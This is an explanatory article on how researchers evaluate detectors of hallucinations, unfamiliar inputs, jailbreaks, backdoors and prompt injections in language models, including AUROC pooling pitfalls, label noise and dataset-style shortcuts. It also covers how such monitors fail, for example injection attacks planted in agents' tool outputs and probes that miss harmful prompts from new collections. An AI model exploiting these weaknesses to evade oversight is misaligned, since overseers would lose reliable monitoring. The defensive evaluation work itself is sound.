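The idea comes from image recognition. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used one kind of score to detect both unfamiliar images and images that an attacker had subtly altered. At each layer of an image classifier, the method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A new image's score at that layer is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class.

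The approach assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that when the distances were also used to classify images, as a test of this assumption, they worked about as well as the network's own softmax or better.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring an image, they changed its pixels slightly in the direction that brought it closer to the nearest class. They then combined the scores from all the layers in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression.

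The logistic regression learns its weights from examples of normal and abnormal images, so weights that suit one kind of abnormality may fail on another. Suppose an altered image has a distance of 9 at an early layer and 2 at a late one, while a normal image has 3 and 4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the altered image scores 7.6 and the normal one 3.2. With the weights reversed, the same distances give the altered image 3.4 and the normal one 3.8, so the detector wrongly ranks the normal image as more abnormal.

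### Image-era scores for false answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat a language model as a classifier with a huge number of classes, one for each possible next token. In its last step, the model combines the final hidden state, z, with each token's list of weights, w. This gives each token a raw score called a logit, and the model's top choice is the token with the highest logit. The researchers adapt two scores from work on classifiers, where the scores are used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

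NCI measures how strongly the hidden state points towards the top choice:

NCI = w_top · (z − μ) / |z − μ|

where μ is the average hidden state over the training data. The other score, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before a rival token became the top choice. For one rival, this distance is

(logit of top choice − logit of rival) / |w_top − w_rival|

fDBD averages this distance over many rivals and divides the result by |z − μ|. For both scores, the detector takes the average over all the tokens in the answer. Low values suggest uncertainty, so the sign has to be reversed for a higher score to mean more abnormal.

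The distance contains information that the token probabilities don't. Suppose two tokens both have logits 2 below the top token's, so they are equally probable. If the first token's weight vector differs from the top token's by a vector of length 1, and the second's by a vector of length 4, the distances are 2/1 = 2 and 2/4 = 0.5. A much smaller change in the hidden state is therefore enough to make the model switch to the second token.

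The training data is rarely available, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replaced μ with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. For Llama 3.2 3B, this point is the origin, so NCI is the top logit divided by the norm of the hidden state.

They also tried estimating μ from the training questions of CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. This gave NCI an AUROC of 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632, while using the origin as μ gave 0.661. The origin version doesn't compare the answer with any reference data, so it measures confidence, although the formula comes from OOD detection.

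The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. AQuA, like GSM8K, is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
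| Qwen2.5 7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

fDBD beats perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11 and adds less than a millisecond to the 32 or so that Llama takes per token. Perplexity isn't always the strongest simple rival, though. On CSQA with Llama, a score that uses the model's highest token probability reached 0.660, level with NCI. AQuA has only 254 questions, so differences of a few hundredths there could easily be noise.

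Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested both scores only on false answers. They found an advantage on TruthfulQA too, but warn that it can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. The results show that a formula used for one problem can also work on another, but not that a detector of false answers would also catch strange prompts or jailbreaks.

### Combining several scores in one test

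Li and colleagues also borrowed from OOD detection, but what they borrowed was a way to combine scores. After turning each of K scores into a p-value, their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any position j in that order, the p-value is at most

α × j / [K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

where α is the false positive rate (FPR) that the operator will accept. (The full version tightens this slightly to allow for the limited size of the calibration set.) With seven scores and a limit of 10%, one p-value of 0.55% or less is enough for an alarm, and so are seven p-values of 3.9% or less.

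Li and colleagues combined measures of disagreement among sampled answers, including several forms of semantic entropy. Averaged over all their models and datasets, the combination had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for simply averaging the scores. The gain is modest, but the best single score changed from dataset to dataset, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to pick. Poor scores can still weaken the combination. With Qwen3 4B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, some of the entropy scores did so poorly that two of the other scores beat the combination.

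They tested the procedure only on hallucination, but the mathematics doesn't require every score to measure the same kind of abnormality. An operator could use one score for false answers, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for attacks. The calibration cases would then have to be normal in all three respects.

This would make each detector stricter. With three scores and an overall limit of 5%, a single low p-value triggers an alarm only if it is at most 0.9%. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.92 for its own kind of abnormality, and its scores for normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Used alone at an FPR of 5%, it detects 64% of abnormal cases, but only 36% at an FPR of 0.9%.

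If the three detectors look for unrelated things, giving each a third of the 5% limit would be better. The same detector would then catch 45%, and the overall FPR would still be at most 5%. The formula that Li and colleagues use is useful when several scores tend to rise together, which is more likely for seven measures of disagreement than for three detectors with different targets.

### Recipes refitted for each task

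Three other methods have been tested on more than one kind of abnormality. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a model's hidden states vary as it processes text. Zhou and colleagues look for unusual activity in selected layers, an approach they call hidden state forensics. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance again, but estimates it in a way that tolerates bad reference data.

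| Method | False answers | Unfamiliar inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettori and colleagues, Llama 7B | AUROC 0.894 | AUROC 0.924 | No results |
| Zhou and colleagues, average of four models | Accuracy 83.4% | No results | Accuracy 98.5% for jailbreaks, 94.7% for backdoors |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | AUROC 0.751 on one dataset, 0.557 on another | No results | Images only |

In every row, the researchers refitted the method for each task, so none of these figures comes from a single fitted detector that handles false answers, unfamiliar inputs and attacks.

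*EigenTrack* takes the hidden states of several early layers over a sliding window of recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance, as EigenScore does for sampled answers. It summarizes the eigenvalues in 22 numbers per step. One is the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total, which is higher when the shares are more even. Another measures how far the eigenvalues are from those of pure noise. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to classify the sequence.

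The test for unfamiliar inputs used general questions from the WebQuestions dataset as normal cases and examples from Eurlex, a legal dataset, as abnormal ones. The two datasets differ in subject and probably in style, so this may be an easy test. EigenTrack's AUROC on Llama 7B was 0.924, but two older detection scores reached 0.921 and 0.920 without any abnormal training examples, while EigenTrack was trained on labelled ones.

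The hallucination test paired each passage with either its true question or a random question that another model had written. A detector could do well by recognizing that the question doesn't fit the passage. If the detector did this, the test was partly a test of odd inputs, and it would be less surprising that one method did well at detecting both hallucinations and odd inputs.

The explanation for EigenTrack's success is also inconsistent. Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinations raise the entropy of the eigenvalues, but later attribute the method's success partly to reduced entropy. A trained classifier can work even if the explanation for it is wrong, but the contradiction weakens the argument that both problems produce a common pattern in the hidden states.

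In *hidden state forensics*, Zhou and colleagues compare the average activity of each layer on normal and abnormal examples, and keep the layers where the averages differ most. A small neural network then classifies each input. The accuracies in the table are for a version that only counts how many neurons in each chosen layer exceed a threshold. The choice of layers and the classifier are specific to one kind of abnormality.

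The 98.5% for jailbreaks is an average over five test sets, four of attacks and one of ordinary instructions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 80%. On Llama 2, the classifier also caught 92% of 200 jailbreaks from a program that had supplied none of its training data. These results are some evidence that one fitted detector can cover several kinds of *attack*.

The 83.4% for false answers averages very different results across three datasets. The classifier was right 56% of the time on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%, and about 97% of the time on the other two. One of those was HaluEval, and Chundru and Biswas found that its false answers can be easy to recognize even without the source. A larger version of the classifier, which reads the activations themselves, averaged 68% on TruthfulQA.

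The useful layers also varied from model to model, so any common signature of abnormal behaviour isn't in the same place in every model. Each block of a language model has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. In detecting false answers from Llama 2 7B, the neuron counts were 81% accurate using the feed-forward layers alone and 72% accurate using the attention layers alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 50% with the feed-forward layers and 81% with the attention layers.

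*Robust Mahalanobis distance.* A few bad reference cases can greatly distort an ordinary mean and covariance. Suppose nine of ten reference values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the tenth is a mislabelled case at 30. The mean of all ten is 3 and the standard deviation is about 9, so a new case at 6 is about a third of a standard deviation from the mean. Without the mislabelled case, it would be six standard deviations away.

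Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore compute the mean and covariance from only the most tightly packed subset of the reference cases. In another version, they discard individual numbers within a vector instead of whole cases. If the normal data has several classes, each gets its own mean and covariance, and the score is the distance to the nearest class.

This protection may also remove useful data. Feng and colleagues stopped their detector from flagging harmless Swahili by adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, but a robust estimator would probably discard those conversations as contamination. The operator would have to make Swahili a separate class, and 20 examples are very few for estimating a covariance.

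Zhang, Hu and colleagues got their best results on a different problem, telling AI-written text from human writing. The AUROC was 0.969 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.80 to 0.82 for three Gemini models. For detecting false answers, it was 0.751 on HaluEval and 0.557 on a set of biographical sentences with Wikipedia evidence.

They conclude that the HaluEval result beats two classifiers that check text against evidence, which had AUROCs of 0.623 and 0.644. But those classifiers need reference text, so their figures presumably come from the biographies, where both did better than the Mahalanobis distance. Distance in embedding space is a poor way to check a biography because a sentence with the wrong birth year has almost the same embedding as one with the right year.

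The experiments with attacks used only image classifiers. The method matched or beat Lee and colleagues' 2018 method on some of the simpler combinations of images and attacks, but did worse on harder ones.

### When the same number points both ways

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one measurement for both vulnerable images and hallucination. The probe is the absolute cosine similarity between the input and the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how poor a model's prediction is, and the gradient is the direction of change in the input that would raise the loss fastest. The probe takes one backward pass through the model, and for a prompt it can be computed before the model starts writing its answer.

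In image classifiers, high values of the probe mark images that an attacker can easily push across the boundary between two classes, but in language models, low values mark prompts likely to lead to hallucination. Zhang, Lou and colleagues suggest that such prompts place too few constraints on what comes next, so the model can make things up. Models behave reliably somewhere between these extremes.

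They support this with an inequality similar to the uncertainty relation in quantum mechanics. Roughly, for a set of inputs weighted towards those that are difficult for the model, it relates the width of the band of difficult cases to how much the model's sensitivity to small changes varies. The product of the two is at least one half, so reducing one raises the minimum for the other.

The inequality is weaker evidence for a common cause than it may seem. It holds for any model with a suitable loss, including one that never hallucinates. It also describes a whole set of inputs, so experiments are needed to justify using it to score a single prompt. Zhang, Lou and colleagues present the principle as a testable way to view both failures and say they didn't set out to build the best detector of either.

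If both patterns occurred in the same model, a single threshold that flags high values of such a probe would catch one kind of abnormality and miss the other, which would score below normal cases. An operator could instead flag values far from the normal range in either direction. It isn't clear that a language model would show both patterns, though, because the attacks in this work are small changes to image pixels, which are quite different from jailbreaks written in fluent English.

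### What pooling does to AUROC

Suppose someone does build one detector for all three tasks and tests it on a mixture of abnormal cases. If every kind of abnormal case is compared with the same normal cases, the pooled AUROC is

pooled AUROC = s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + s₃A₃

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the AUROCs for the three kinds and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are their shares of the abnormal cases. This is the same kind of weighted average as the overall AUROC for LLaDA's repeated and varying errors.

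Take an invented detector with AUROCs of 0.99 for jailbreaks, 0.95 for unfamiliar inputs and 0.55 for false answers.

| Jailbreaks | Unfamiliar inputs | False answers | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 0.83 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.63 |

The detector is the same in every row. Whoever assembles the test set chooses the mixture, often based on which examples are easy to collect. A program can generate thousands of jailbreaks overnight, while false answers need checking, so a mixture chosen for convenience may be closer to the row with 80% jailbreaks than to the real traffic of an ordinary chatbot, where false answers are probably far more common than attacks.

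A pooled figure of 0.83 could also come from a detector that reaches 0.83 on each kind of abnormality, but that detector would behave very differently from the invented one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold flags 5% of normal cases, the invented detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and 75% of unfamiliar inputs, but only 7% of false answers.

The formula takes the AUROCs of the combined score. If an operator runs three separate detectors and uses the highest of their scores, the detectors' individual AUROCs can't be used in the formula, because normal cases have three chances to score high. Suppose the three scores are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution on normal cases, and each detector has an AUROC of 0.92 for its own kind of abnormality but doesn't respond to the other kinds. The AUROC of the highest score is then about 0.86 for every kind.

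### When each kind has its own normal cases

The simple formula also fails when researchers test each kind against different normal cases. Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreaks to ordinary instructions, hallucinations to questions with correct answers, and backdoor prompts to prompts without the hidden trigger. Pooling such tests would also compare each abnormal case to the normal cases from the other tests, so the pooled AUROC would depend on comparisons that nobody had reported.

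With two kinds, there are four comparisons:

pooled AUROC = s₁t₁A₁₁ + s₁t₂A₁₂ + s₂t₁A₂₁ + s₂t₂A₂₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the fractions of the normal cases that come from tests 1 and 2, and A₁₂ is the chance that an abnormal case from test 1 scores higher than a normal case from test 2. The separate results give only A₁₁ and A₂₂.

Pooling the tests for different kinds of abnormality can make a detector look worse. Suppose jailbreaks score around 0.9 and ordinary instructions around 0.7, while false answers score around 0.4 and correct answers around 0.2, with no overlap between the groups. The detector has an AUROC of 1 on each test separately. But false answers always score below ordinary instructions, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75 if the four groups are the same size. Any threshold low enough to catch the false answers also flags all the ordinary instructions, so no single threshold works for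 both tests.

It can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose the scores in each test are random, so both AUROCs are 0.5, but every case in test 1 scores higher than every case in test 2. Test 1 has 90 abnormal cases and 10 normal ones, and test 2 has 10 abnormal and 90 normal. The pooled AUROC is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90

The detector has only learned to tell which test a case came from.

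A fair test of an all-purpose detector would therefore compare each kind of abnormality with the same set of cases, all of them normal in every respect. The harmless prompts in a jailbreak test may not qualify, since the model may have answered some of them falsely. The detector would also need to score the same unit in all three tasks, such as a prompt together with its answer. Researchers could then report the AUROC for each kind of abnormality and the share of each kind caught at one common threshold.

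Feng and colleagues come close to this with MOOD, though they don't test for ordinary factual errors. They fitted one combined detector, set one threshold on one collection of safe conversations, and reported each kind of failure separately. The detector caught most jailbreaks but almost no insecure code, which an average alone would have hidden.

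## How labels and test sets distort the score

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores match the labels in one test set. If the labels are wrong, or if abnormal cases differ from normal ones in some irrelevant way, a detector can do well on the test but fail in use.

### Labels based on word overlap

Many papers on hallucination label answers by ROUGE-L, which compares each answer with a short reference answer. In its usual form, the score is

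ROUGE-L = 2 × S / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

where S is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. A common rule counts an answer as false if it scores below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this rule goes wrong. In one, the reference answer is "1813" and the model gives the same year in a 12-word sentence. The score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15, so the correct answer counts as false. Against a one-word reference, no answer of six or more words can pass, because its score is at most 2/7, or 0.29. But a short false answer can pass. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

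The researchers had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from three datasets, including NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which compared it with the reference answer. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% correct and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.0% correct, so the labels differ for at least 31% of the answers. The table shows the AUROCs for these answers.

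| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE labels, the length of the answer beats every detector. With the judge's labels, perplexity falls from 0.852 to 0.584, and semantic entropy moves from fourth among the detectors to first. (The paper puts perplexity's fall at 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure.)

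These are among the largest drops in the paper. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity's AUC on Llama rose slightly with the judge's labels, from 0.715 to 0.725, while EigenScore's fell from 0.763 to 0.686. The gaps on Mistral also narrowed when the prompt included five example answers, which show the model how brief to be. With those examples, perplexity's AUC on NQ-Open fell by 0.17 instead of 0.27.

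Perplexity's 0.852 may be even less meaningful than it looks. Several AUROCs in the paper are close to 0.5, the level of guessing, but none is below it, so the researchers probably looked at the labels before deciding whether high or low values of each score indicated a hallucination. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. If ROUGE marks long answers as false, low perplexity predicts its labels, and the 0.852 may come from treating low perplexity, rather than high, as a sign of hallucination.

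The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. After four repetitions, an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Checking the labels by hand

Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed with 40.1% of ROUGE's "false" labels, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers people considered false, so ROUGE did worse here because it labelled more correct answers false.

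The researchers deliberately drew on cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so 40.1% isn't ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers. Across all of NQ-Open, ROUGE labelled 92.2% of the answers false and the judge labelled 61.0% false. By the judge's standard, then, at most 66% (61.0/92.2) of ROUGE's "false" labels were right.

People rejected about a quarter of the judge's "false" labels in this difficult sample. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven automatic methods with human labels for 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Language models acting as judges agreed best with people, as did AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another. The researchers warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector, because the two may make the same mistakes.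 *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that a judge's labels can also change with the prompt, with the choice of model, or when the same judge is asked again.

### Random errors and shared errors

Wrong labels do different kinds of damage, depending on whether the errors are related to the detector's scores. Suppose they aren't. Let *a* be the share of "abnormal" labels that are wrong, *b* the share of "normal" labels that are wrong, and A the AUROC with perfect labels. Then

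measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

To see why, take a random pair with one case labelled abnormal and one labelled normal. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and both are wrong with probability ab, which reverses the comparison. If only one label is wrong, the two cases are of the same kind, and either is equally likely to score higher. Adding up these possibilities gives the formula.

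An early labelling mistake in the work for *Passing the Test You Trained On* shows how large the effect can be. The researcher planted attacks in the data that an agent's tools return, then labelled an output as an attack if it contained the exact text of one. But AgentDojo, the simulated environment, breaks long lines differently, so the search missed every output with one of the three attack templates. In the test set, 144 of the 729 outputs labelled benign would have been attacks. With a = 0 and b = 144/729 = 0.20, a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of about 0.90. The researcher fixed the problem by running the same tool calls with and without the attacks and comparing the outputs.

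Random errors of this kind shrink the gap between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking. Errors that depend on the same cue as a detector can change it. Suppose the length of an answer is unrelated to its truth, and a labeller marks every answer of more than five words as false and the rest as true. A detector that uses only length would then have an AUROC of 1 against those labels, although its AUROC against the truth is 0.5.

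Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Length was competitive with proper detectors when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when they came from a judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports that someone can also improve a chosen detector's rank by picking a convenient labelling method.

### Length as a real cue

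Answer length did better in *The Illusion of Progress*, even with the judge's labels. When the prompts included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, higher than EigenScore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) and slightly lower than semantic entropy (0.732). On Llama, it scored 0.721, lower than perplexity (0.784) and semantic entropy (0.773).

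False answers tended to be longer, perhaps because one invented claim leads to others. The judge's labels also counted refusals as hallucinations, which may have added to the difference in length, because a refusal usually takes a full sentence where a correct answer might take one word. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open. Mistral refused only 117, so refusals can't explain much of its result.

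If false answers are also longer in ordinary use, an operator can reasonably use length as a warning sign, though an instruction to answer in one word could remove it. A detector that has to sample ten answers should do clearly better than a count of their words.

### Answers that leak into the input

The text in a test set can also reveal the correct label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from such clues. In four of their six datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model reads text containing a correct answer and a false one instead of writing its own, and the detector uses the resulting hidden states. The detector may then respond to the wording of the answers, whether or not the model is uncertain.

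To measure this, they built a baseline that compares only the words of the false and correct answers, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Two of their methods that rely on the supplied answers reached 1.00 on HaluEval, only 0.02 above the baseline.

But the baseline uses the reference answer, which most detectors don't have in normal use. Its score of 0.98 shows that the words are enough to detect hallucinations when the reference answer is available, but not that every high-scoring detector relied on them. A more direct test used DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which measures how hidden states change between layers. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Many other methods, including the SAPLMA probe, scored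 close to 0.5 on HaluEval even with the supplied answers, so those answers don't help every detector.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, don't put the correct answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, and DRIFT, the researchers' own, both reached about 0.91. The paper gives two figures for the word baseline, 0.77 in a table and about 0.50 in a diagram. If 0.77 is right, wording may explain part of the probes' success here too.

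RAGTruth contains human-labeled answers that are supposed to be based on supplied documents. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table, all but two methods had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, so none of those did much better than guessing. The exceptions were PRISM, with 0.39, and one of their own methods, which measures how much hidden states vary among sampled answers, with 0.78. The paper's text gives the 0.43 to 0.57 range for every method.

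The study tested all 22 methods on only one of its 12 models, Llama 3.3 70B. It tested a few methods on the other 11, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across all 12 models, so that result is fairly broad, while the RAGTruth result comes from one model.

It also looks much too pessimistic in light of later work. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth and tested them on 2,700 others. With hidden states from four models, the AUROCs were between 0.879 and 0.894.

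The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 answers from RAGTruth, with at most 400 for training, and DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each answer. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can memorise its training set without learning anything general. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem even with 15,090 answers. Their probes' AUROCs were 0.09 to 0.20 higher on the training data than on the test data. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers reduced the gap to about 0.01.

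Methods that measure uncertainty were at a disadvantage for a different reason. GPT-4 and five other models wrote the answers in RAGTruth, but these methods measured Llama's uncertainty about each answer instead of the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

Rathmayr and colleagues also report the AUROC of length alone for each kind of task in RAGTruth. It was 0.482 for data-to-text, 0.515 for summaries and 0.712 for question answering. Their probes scored roughly 0.87 on both data-to-text and question answering, but their lead over length was almost 0.4 on data-to-text and only about 0.15 on question answering, a difference that a single baseline for the whole dataset would have hidden.

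### The style of a dataset

When harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, a probe can get a high AUROC just by telling the collections apart.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two collections, but they missed most harmful prompts from new collections. Probes trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench.

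HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts here, so these figures are true positive rates at a fixed threshold, and neither collection has an AUROC by itself. The probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a new set of harmless instructions, and nine of the 14 flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. A threshold that was too strict for the new collections could lower the true positive rates of probes that rank prompts well, but no threshold would make such probes flag a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones.

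This may be because Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would do well on its own test set but miss most of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues tested for such cues by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a prompt and keep its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the share fell sharply, for example from 79% to 4% for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts based on AdvBench. Some of the replacements were odd because GPT-4o had to choose words that resembled the originals. Still, the effect of rephrasing is hard to explain if the probes were detecting harm.

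A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, and mostly above 95%. So a detector could do well on the original test without using a language model's hidden states.

More varied training data reduces the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every collection supplies both training and test prompts. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. For a small Qwen model, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

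The official test sets didn't reveal this weakness. The Llama probe's AUROC on them was 0.997 because the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection from features of the hidden states with 96.6% accuracy. The collection often determines the label, since 11 of the 17 collections in the main test (counting two merged collections as one) contained only harmful or only harmless prompts.

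Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised accuracy on the left-out collections by more than 0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions in the hidden states that best identify a collection lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. This may be because a prompt's subject is evidence both of which collection it came from and of whether it is harmful.

### Prompt-injection detectors on new inputs

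Operators usually download finished detectors, which may have been trained on the benchmarks used to test them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. One benchmark, BIPIA, plants attacks in emails, tables and code. For another, AgentDojo, the researcher planted attacks in tool outputs using three templates (the "matched" set) and five others (the "shifted" set). The table gives AUROCs for two detectors and for two language models that were shown the user's request when judging each output.

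| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo, matched | AgentDojo, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Changing the benchmark had a large effect on the results, while changing the attack templates had almost none. On BIPIA, ProtectAI v2 tended to give harmless text higher attack scores than actual attacks.

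Some of the stability between the matched and shifted sets comes from how the researcher built them. The agent's tool calls produce 339 outputs, of which 144 contain text that an attacker could alter. All 144 carried an attack, so the harmless cases in both sets are the same 195 outputs, repeated once for each template. These include simple confirmations, which look different from an email or a calendar entry. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising the type of output instead of the attack. Adding clean versions of the 144 outputs to the harmless cases would remove this cue.

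PIGuard's training data helps explain its score of 0.99. The data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, with 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. The table uses only attacks from the test half, none of which appear in PIGuard's training data. But they come from the same source as the training attacks and are placed in the same kinds of text, so PIGuard's task was easier than it would be on an operator's own data.

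Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was new. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short prompts. The researcher placed all 62 in product names returned by a simulated shop's tools. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

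By contrast, the Horizon-Labs detector was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. It caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, although an audit found none of the three benchmarks' attack texts in its training sources. The form of the training inputs seems to matter more than the particular attacks, but only these two detectors had enough published data to audit.

### Checks on a reported AUROC

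The easiest check is *a text-only baseline*, such as the length of each text or a word-count classifier trained on the same data as the detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any result within 0.05 of their word baseline. But a detector can have a similar AUROC without using the same cue. To test whether it relies on length, researchers can compute the AUROC using only pairs of abnormal and normal texts of about the same length. If the AUROC drops to 0.5, the detector was probably measuring length.

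*Shuffled labels* give an average AUROC close to 0.5 for any detector, because random labels have no connection with its scores. The average therefore doesn't help to judge a detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels 30 times and got averages close to 0.5 even for results they attribute to leaked answers. The spread of the shuffled AUROCs does show how much a detector's AUROC can vary by chance on a small test set, but 30 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.03.

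A more useful check is to shuffle all the labels at the start and repeat the whole procedure, including training and the choice of layers and score direction. If the average AUROC is then above 0.5, some step has used the test labels. This check won't detect leaked answers or differences in style, because shuffling also breaks their connection with the labels.

*Held-out sources* show whether a detector relies on differences in style, provided that the whole source stays out of training. If the source contains only attacks, researchers also need to hold out a harmless source, because AUROC can't be computed without both classes. The harmless source should preferably have the same format and subjects, or the detector can again succeed by telling the two sources apart. For a finished detector, researchers have to search the training data for the benchmark's texts, which they can do only if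 the developer has published that data.

Checking labels by hand is most useful on a random sample, because a sample of disputed cases can't show how often the labels are wrong overall. If people find that 20% of the "abnormal" labels and 10% of the "normal" ones are wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.78 would be 0.5 + (0.78 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.90 with perfect labels. This correction is valid only if the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, which researchers can check by comparing the scores of correctly and wrongly labelled cases within each true class.

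## What ROC AUC hides when abnormal cases are rare

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the average true positive rate (TPR) over all false positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 100%. A detector in use has one threshold and therefore one FPR, usually a low one. At an FPR of 50%, it would flag half of all normal traffic, which few operators could tolerate. Yet the half of the plot with FPRs above 50% contributes at least half of the area, because TPR never falls as FPR rises.

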